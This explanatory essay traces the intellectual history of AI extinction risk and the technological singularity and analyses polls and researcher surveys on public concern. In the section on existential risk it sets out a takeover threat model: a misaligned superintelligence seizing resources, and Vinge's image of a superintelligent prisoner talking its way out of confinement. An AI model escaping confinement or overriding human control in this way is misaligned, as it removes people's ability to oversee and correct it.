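# Why attention to AI extinction risk and the technological singularity has grown

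## The ideas and the question of why they spread

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause the death of every human. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers worked out most of the theory between the 1950s and the 1990s, and it had a small audience for a long time.

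By 2026 the heads of large companies used the same vocabulary in public. In July Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted the remark and noted that Elon Musk had argued the same since January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), a lecture he had just given to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok.

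### Good's intelligence explosion

Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them at some stage to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, described a particular way in which this could happen quickly. The best-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs as follows:

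1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design better machines than any human engineer can.
3. A better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

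Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

The second step follows from the definition. It is still uncertain whether people can build the first machine, and whether each improvement would be large enough to make another possible. Good gave more attention to the first question. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962),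 Good had imagined the progression in more detail. Engineers start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a baby, and then need only a small further increase to reach "the baby Newton". They educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design.

Good said little about the size of each improvement, beyond betting that machine intelligence has no ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who took up the argument decades later, stated the condition for an explosion more exactly in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. For it to happen, each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average *k*. One improvement leads to *k* more in the next round, *k*² in the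 round after that, and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements, and then progress dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. A small difference in *k* therefore determines whether the result is a modest gain or an explosion, and Good did not estimate *k*.

AI companies now discuss Good's loop as an engineering prospect and call it "recursive self-improvement", meaning that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It also said, "We are not there yet." The figure shows that AI speeds up part of the work, but it is a poor guide to *k*, because eight times as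 much code need not make the next model eight times better, or better at designing its own successor.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. He saw promise in the machine as well as danger. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, Good valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

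### Vinge's horizon

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought Good had left out the disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits.

Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely joined to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. The first three depend heavily on computer hardware, and its steady improvement was his main evidence. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates,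 saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said he could be wrong. If brain cells do far more computing than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why he expected the future to become unpredictable. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Forecasters assume that humans are the cleverest actors, and once that assumption fails, "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they could no longer write believable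 stories about the far future.

Vinge called the event a singularity, a word mathematicians use for a point where a function breaks down, as 1/*x* does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation in the 1950s, apparently about ordinary technological progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He doubted that any government could prevent it, since a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He listed physical extinction as one possible outcome and suspected it was not the most frightening.

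### Three senses of "singularity"

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for largely unrelated claims. In the same essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a much bolder one.

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
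| Horizon of prediction | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about what follows | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | The feedback runs away and soon produces superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

A person can hold all three core claims at once, but their strong versions conflict. Suppose an engineer extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 and describes the world of that year. She accepts the strong claim about accelerating change. She has to reject the strong horizon claim, because she is forecasting the behaviour of minds cleverer than her own, and the strong explosion claim, because such minds would improve chips faster than Moore's law predicts.

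The horizon sense of "singularity", in which events beyond a certain point cannot be predicted, is also awkward for anyone who warns of extinction, because a warning is a prediction. Yudkowsky's own illustration of the horizon suggests that people can have some confidence about a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot tell where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move next, but can be fairly sure of losing to it.

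Journalists and technologists still use "singularity" in different senses. In a report on Altman's remark, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the word for AI that surpasses humans. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026), published a day later, uses it for AI that can improve itself. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also used self-improvement as the test, and concluded that the singularity had not arrived. Clark used the word more loosely, for science moving so fast that humans struggle to keep up. He could therefore announce the singularity four months after his own company had written that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Counting mentions of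 "singularity" to measure the spread of a belief therefore combines several beliefs.

### Existential risk and the core worry

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. He called risks that are both global and terminal "existential", meaning that their outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

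The part of Bostrom's definition after "or" covers disasters that people survive, so a poll about existential risk measures something different from a poll about human extinction. One of his examples is a world government so stable and so hostile to technology that humanity never develops any further. Another is a small group that controls the first superintelligence and permanently imposes its own values on everyone. Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in his classification, once as a cause of sudden extinction and once as a takeover that leaves some form of advanced civilisation in place with the wrong goals. Bostrom acknowledged that his definition also involves a value judgement, because deciding that potential has been lost requires some idea of what would have been worth having.

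In 2002, Bostrom ranked AI fourth among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans might unknowingly be living. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

The worry about superintelligence, an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, comes down to four premises:

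1. People will at some point be able to build a superintelligence.
2. Its makers may fail to give it the goals they intend. In Bostrom's example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, which kills the person who asked.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, and humans need some of those same resources to live.
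4. People could not reliably confine or stop a mind so far beyond their own. Vinge compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and who in time talks his way out with "helpful advice".

If all four premises hold, a superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. It could do so without hating people. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and attributed the danger to indifference and competition for scarce resources. The argument also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. An explosion would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake, but the premises could also hold for a superintelligence that took decades to arrive.

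### Awareness, concern and priority

Growing attention to these ideas can mean a rise in unprompted awareness, concern or priority. Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI when an interviewer asks what could cause human extinction. Concern is the share who say they are worried when asked directly about the danger. Priority is how high people rank the danger against other harms from AI or other public issues.

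A voter who has never thought much about AI extinction risk might say "nuclear war" when a pollster asks what could wipe out humanity. If the pollster then asks whether she worries that AI could do it, she might say yes, somewhat. On election day, she might vote based on the cost of housing. She would raise the level of concern measured in polls, but not unprompted awareness of the risk or the priority voters give it.

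Rises in awareness and in concern need different explanations. People can name a danger unprompted only if they have already met the idea through a film, a book, a news report or a friend, so a rise in awareness points to some channel that spread it. Concern can rise without such a channel, because the survey question itself supplies the idea, and a general dislike of AI or of the companies behind it may be enough to produce a worried answer. Politicians have most reason to watch priority, meaning how high people rank the risk among their worries, because a low-ranked worry seldom changes a vote.

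It also matters whose attention grew, because an explanation that fits investors in California may not fit retired voters in Ohio at all. Technologists build AI systems or fund the companies that do. Scientists study AI, at those companies or in universities. Politicians choose which dangers to hold hearings and pass laws about, and the general public mostly hears about the subject from the other groups and the press. These groups overlap. Clark, for example, was a technology journalist before he worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and he describes himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people behind them.

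An explanation of why a belief spread does not settle whether the belief is true, since a company can profit from an accurate warning and careful people can pass on a mistaken one. There are six main explanations for the growth of attention:

- The singularity appeals to people because it retells a religious story, with a coming end and a hope of salvation, in the language of engineering.
- A small community of committed people, with money from a few wealthy donors, built the institutions that developed the idea and the audience that listened to it.
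- Popular books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, carried the argument from specialists to general readers and to famous people who repeated it.
- AI systems became so much more capable that the warnings sounded plausible, and respected scientists began to give them.
- AI companies gain from talk of extinction, because it makes their products seem powerful and can draw attention away from the harm those products already do.
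- The political climate decides which warnings politicians and journalists take up, and this one reached them at a favourable moment.

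## How much public and expert attention has grown

Attention to AI extinction risk has grown unevenly since 2022. The share of Americans who name AI without prompting as a possible cause of human extinction has more than tripled, from a low base. Nearly half of Americans already said they were worried in the spring of 2023, and concern has since risen sharply among liberals but not among conservatives. Few voters rank AI among their main issues. AI researchers' typical estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2016, but many more of them wanted society to put effort into preventing it.

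### Unprompted awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to make the public aware of threats to humanity, began surveying Americans in December 2022, within weeks of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT. In the main question, which is open-ended, people list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk, but an answer of "technology" does not count.

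For each survey, the group recruited about 300 adults living in the United States and fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey, apparently from 2026.

Because the samples are small, the difference between two of these surveys would have a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points even if Prolific's members were a random sample of Americans. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is about three times the margin.

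Otto, who wrote up the results for the Observatory, calls the method rough because some participants do not take every question seriously and some give contradictory answers. He therefore puts little weight on the 24% by itself, but considers the upward trend robust. That seems fair, because every round presumably had careless participants, who would distort the percentages more than the trend.

Two other things could make the rise look larger than it was. People who do paid tasks online may have heard of the idea of AI extinction sooner than other Americans. The list also has room for only three answers, so as memories of the COVID-19 pandemic faded after December 2022, some people may have replaced "pandemic" with AI without worrying about AI any more than before.

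### Concern from 2023 to early 2026

The polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in early April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. An earlier question in the poll mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more likely to say they were concerned.

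YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. This time it asked the alarming question later, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Again, 46% were concerned (18% very and 28% somewhat), while one in ten said extinction by AI was impossible.

AI ranked fifth among the nine causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66% of people, a pandemic 53%, climate change 52% and an asteroid 37%. Concern about AI was higher among adults under 30 (60%) than among those aged 65 or older (30%). It was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never used them (37%). Young people probably use AI more, which may explain part of that gap, but the figures still count against the idea that people fear AI because they have never tried it.

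These polls came four months after ChatGPT's release and just after an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in developing large AI systems. They did not measure concern before either event, so they do not capture any rise over that winter.

Polls over the next two years gave conflicting evidence on whether concern was growing. In a 2025 poll that GovTech reported, 58% feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% had agreed with a similar statement, which suggests no growth.

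YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had increased since March of that year. Over the same period, fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, so the growing fear of extinction was not simply part of a rise in every worry about AI.

In April 2023, 44% of respondents to a YouGov poll thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, whose wording and surrounding questions differed, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 63% that humans would lose control of it, according to Android Central. In the same poll, 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% must have thought it likely that AI would both help solve such problems and destroy humanity.

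Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Any explanation that should apply to everyone, such as the growing ability of AI systems, has to account for why the share of concerned conservatives barely changed.

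### The polls of September and October 2026

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI, and several pollsters, within three weeks of one another, asked the public about extinction.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the political news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. This included 17% who said it was "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. The total was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Donald Trump's voters.

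CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The question was about harm in general, and someone can fear that AI will wreck hospital records or a power grid without expecting it to kill everyone.

The highest figure came at the end of the month, when 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Worry was also growing in Britain after a week of public warnings, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

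The 63% and 73% figures are not reliable evidence of a surge from the 46% of 2023, because the questions were different. Neither Politico nor Quinnipiac has an earlier poll with the same wording for comparison. Quinnipiac did repeat one broader question, and in September 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Even if the September warnings frightened people, they did not noticeably change how people thought AI would affect their own lives.

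The gap between the parties also depended on the question. Harris and Trump voters were 10 points apart when Politico asked whether the risk was at least moderate. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. Most people in both parties seem to accept that there is some danger, but Democrats are much more likely to call it grave.

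The October polls were about AI more generally. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Later that month, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). These figures don't measure fear of extinction, because people could give the same answers while thinking about jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork.

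### How a question turns 24% into 73%

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, far below the September figures (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A few months earlier, YouGov had asked about technology in general in *Technology and Its Effects* (2026). The table lists these results with the others.

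| Source and date | Sample | What the person had to do or believe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, latest survey | About 300 US adults on Prolific | Name AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 24% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | 2,177 US adult citizens | Be concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
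| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Be concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in the questions alone could produce most of the spread, though some may come from real change between spring and September and some from differences between samples. For example, the same 100 Americans could answer the first and last questions on the same afternoon and give answers that match the published results.

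1. An interviewer asks them to list three things that could cause human extinction. AI appears on 24 of the lists.
2. The interviewer then asks how concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Now 38 say "very" and 35 say "somewhat", which makes 73.
3. If the 24 who listed AI are all among the 73, another 49 people worry about AI when asked but did not bring it up themselves.

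Some of those 49 had never connected AI with extinction until the interviewer did. Others had, but listed three dangers they ranked higher, such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which left no room for AI however much it worried them. The second question also has a lower threshold. "Threaten" is weaker than "cause", "potentially" includes remote chances, and people who are only somewhat concerned are counted. Counting only the "very concerned" would have made Quinnipiac's headline figure 38%.

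All 100 people have kept the same opinions, so a journalist who treated 24% and 73% as two points in one trend would wrongly report that fear of AI had tripled.

YouGov's 2023 poll shows that naming a cause can affect how concerned people say they are about human extinction. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a danger, and 43% were concerned. When it later asked about AI ending the human race, 46% were concerned, although AI is only one possible cause. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it. The same habit may have affected the 41% in the table, since that question asked about "a technology" without naming AI.

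Smaller changes of wording can make little difference. In the same 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it quoted the open letter's warning, and 60% when it also quoted the critics' reply. Asking people to think of an answer instead of choosing one probably affects results more than adding a sentence of argument.

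### Priority

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% among voters as a whole.

Voters' expectations of extinction were a very poor guide to whether they treated AI as a political issue. Some may have told the pollster "likely" without really believing it. Others may have believed it but expected extinction to come long after their own deaths, or doubted that any politician could prevent it. The poll results can't distinguish between these explanations, and they predate the September warnings.

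Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, found in 2025 that people put it last among the AI dangers they were asked about. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. Worry about jobs has grown too. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

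Quinnipiac's September poll also asked people to choose between two dangers, and more were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Even in this poll, which found the highest level of concern, a minority chose the danger that Good, Vinge and Bostrom described, a machine that nobody can control. But people who chose human misuse may also be worried about extinction, for example if they fear that terrorists will use AI to design a plague.

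An AP-NORC poll seems to point the other way. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. But people who rate items one at a time can call all of them important, whereas Jain's voters could choose only two. The AP-NORC respondents did distinguish between goals, since only about half gave promoting innovation the same rating. Still, ranking human control high among the aims of AI policy doesn't mean they would rank AI policy high among political issues.

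### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, about one in five of those invited. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) describes the next one, which 2,778 researchers answered in the autumn of 2023.

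In the central survey question, researchers suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median researcher gave "extremely bad" 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although public discussion of AI changed greatly over that period.

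Researchers did not come to think a disaster more probable, but their other answers changed. In the first two surveys, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of reaching that level by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. The share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023.

Researchers also disagree widely, which a median does not show. In 2023, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their answers varied with the wording, much as the public's do. When asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median answer of 5%. Another group, chosen at random, was asked about the same outcome resulting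 from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way that AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, and those with strong views about the future of AI may have been more likely to respond. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two. Neither problem would easily explain how the surveys could have missed a large rise in alarm. But the surveys end in 2023, before the advances of the following three years.

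### News coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied how the New York Times covered AI from January 1986 to June 2016. They paid people online to read the paragraphs that mentioned AI, judge how optimistic or pessimistic each one was, and mark particular hopes and fears, such as better health care, lost jobs or loss of control over machines.

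One newspaper's coverage of AI increased sharply after 2009 and stayed more optimistic than pessimistic. Fear of losing control of AI became more than three times as common in that coverage as it had been in the 1980s. This increase came years before ChatGPT, when few members of the public would have named AI as a cause of extinction. But one newspaper with an educated readership is limited evidence of wider attention, and the fear may still have been rare even after it more than tripled.

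The release of ChatGPT brought a much larger and faster change. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles published on widely read English-language news sites in the six months before the release and the six months after. They used software to sort more than 49,000 sentences by the kind of situation each described, then read samples closely. Coverage of AI rose tenfold. Journalists gave more space to experts and political leaders, and linked AI more often with danger. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure rose from 7% to 12% in the same period. News reports may have brought the subject to new people, but the timing doesn't establish this, because the same people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves.

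AI appeared in the news far more often after 2022 than before, but mostly in stories about harms other than extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted the AI risks reported by news outlets in 27 countries into six groups. Risks to society came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on how people think. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental damage.

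## The singularity story and the view that it is a form of religion

Before ChatGPT, the best-known version of the singularity was hopeful. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works on AI at Google, expects humans to merge with their machines, outgrow their bodies and stop dying. Scholars of religion noticed that this closely resembles older promises of salvation. Some critics now compare the fear of extinction to religion too, and argue that both the hope and the fear appeal to people because they retell a religious story.

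### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his reasoning in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded it in a bestselling book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The argument has four steps:

1. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress speeds up.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, and the rate of growth itself rises.
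3. Every method runs out of room in the end. Engineers then switch to a different one, and growth continues.
4. Computing will therefore keep growing exponentially until machines match human brains and go far beyond them.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the latest of five computing methods, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another method to take over.

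He got his dates by extending the curve. In *A Singularity Q + A* (2005), he put the power of a human brain at about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations per second. He thought engineers would have the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He told Science Friday that he had first named 2029 in 1999. He set the singularity at 2045 and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

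In Kurzweil's account, people would overcome death in stages. Biotechnology would slow ageing, then robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside. Finally, people would copy the patterns of their brains into machines and keep backups, so that losing a body would no longer mean dying. *Reinventing Humanity*, his 2006 article for The Futurist, said that people would be able to live as long as they chose. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the date of 2045 and used "singularity" for the merger itself, in which virtual neurons in the cloud extend the brain.

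Kurzweil acknowledged dangers, but the first threat to human existence he described in the 2005 piece was a virus engineered by a terrorist. He opposed giving up the new technologies because he thought a ban would drive the work underground. In the Futurist article he wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". He was not pessimistic about this, because he expects people to become part of the superintelligence. He wrote that AI is "not an alien invasion" in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, for the Next Big Idea Club.

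### Thirty doublings

Much of the story's pull comes from simple arithmetic. Something that grows by its starting amount every year is 31 times as large after 30 years. Something that doubles every year grows much faster:

- After 10 years it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as large.
- After 20 years it is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as large.
- After 30 years it is 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, times as large, which is about a billion.

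Kurzweil liked to tell the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square the total is 18 million trillion, and growing that much rice would take fields twice the area of the Earth. In 2001 Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings since the first programmable computers, which put computing just past the middle of the board.

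He also gave Fortune a real example. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years. After seven, it had done only 1% of the work, and critics called the job impossible. Seven more yearly doublings turn 1% into 128%, so the project could finish on time.

The usual objection is that growth curves flatten. Bacteria in a dish double until they run short of food, and nobody can tell from the early part of the curve when that will happen. According to a review of writing on AI and existential risk by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad applies this objection to the singularity, citing slowing hardware progress, falling research productivity and physical limits on how small transistors can get.

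Kurzweil agrees that progress with each method levels off, but he and Thorstad disagree about whether a new method will always arrive in time to replace it. The arrival of five methods in a century is a good record, but it doesn't guarantee that a sixth will follow.

Kurzweil's later figures show computing power per dollar growing fast, but more slowly than he forecast. In his 2024 book he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Doubling every year over those 18 years or so would have multiplied it by about 262,000. The increase he calculates amounts to one doubling every 16 months. At that pace, computing power per dollar grows about 5.6 million times in 30 years, and a billionfold increase takes 40 years.

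The date of 2045 also depends on how much computing power Kurzweil thinks the singularity requires, which the growth curve cannot show. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, points out that it is unclear why the singularity should come when machines are a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. If a million times were enough, yearly doubling would bring the date forward to 2035.

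### How the forecasts have fared

Kurzweil claims that 86% of the 147 predictions he has made since the 1990s were accurate, according to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*. He did the count himself, and it gives easy and hard forecasts equal weight. The table covers the forecasts most important to the singularity story.

| Forecast | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Nearly right: Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
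| $1,000 buys that much computing power | 2020 | Missed by a factor of ten or more |
| Medicine can overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing | 2010s | Wrong |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Has not happened |
| Tabletop machines make almost anything from cheap raw materials | 2020s | No sign of it yet |
| AI reaches human level | 2029 | Open, and far more plausible than when he made it |
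| Humans merge with AI in the singularity | 2045 | Open |

The second result follows from a chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book. The chart runs to 2023, and its scale stops at a trillion calculations per second per dollar. Even at the top of that scale, $1,000 would buy only a tenth of the computing power he had forecast for 2020.

Kurzweil's predictions about AI have been much better than those about medicine or manufacturing. As late as 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 2060, which made his date of 2029 look far too early. It no longer does. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he still holds to 2029 and thought Musk's guess of 2026 was too soon.

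However, AI did not improve in the way he expected. In 2005 he thought engineers would learn how to build it by scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, but in 2024 he credited new algorithms and huge amounts of data. So far, his prediction of very capable machines, which worries people, has held up better than his predictions of cures and longer lives, which are behind schedule.

### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic religion

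Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, calls this body of belief "Apocalyptic AI". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: a feeling of alienation in the world, a desire for a new, heavenly world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI.

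In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci compared the Book of Revelation, 1 Enoch and similar texts with the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The ancient writers believed that evil ruled the world and that God would soon defeat it. Moravec and Kurzweil complain about bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and they trust evolution and exponential growth to fix this. Believers in Revelation expect glorified bodies in God's kingdom, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual world. Both kinds of writer promise that the dead will return, in Moravec and Kurzweil's case as detailed simulations.

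Kurzweil's life supports the comparison with religion. Geraci's *The Cult of Kurzweil*, in Religion Dispatches, describes the documentary *Transcendent Man*, in which Kurzweil promises to resurrect his father and takes hundreds of supplements in the hope of living until he can upload his mind. Kurzweil has also called his work a spiritual quest and written that a new religion is needed.

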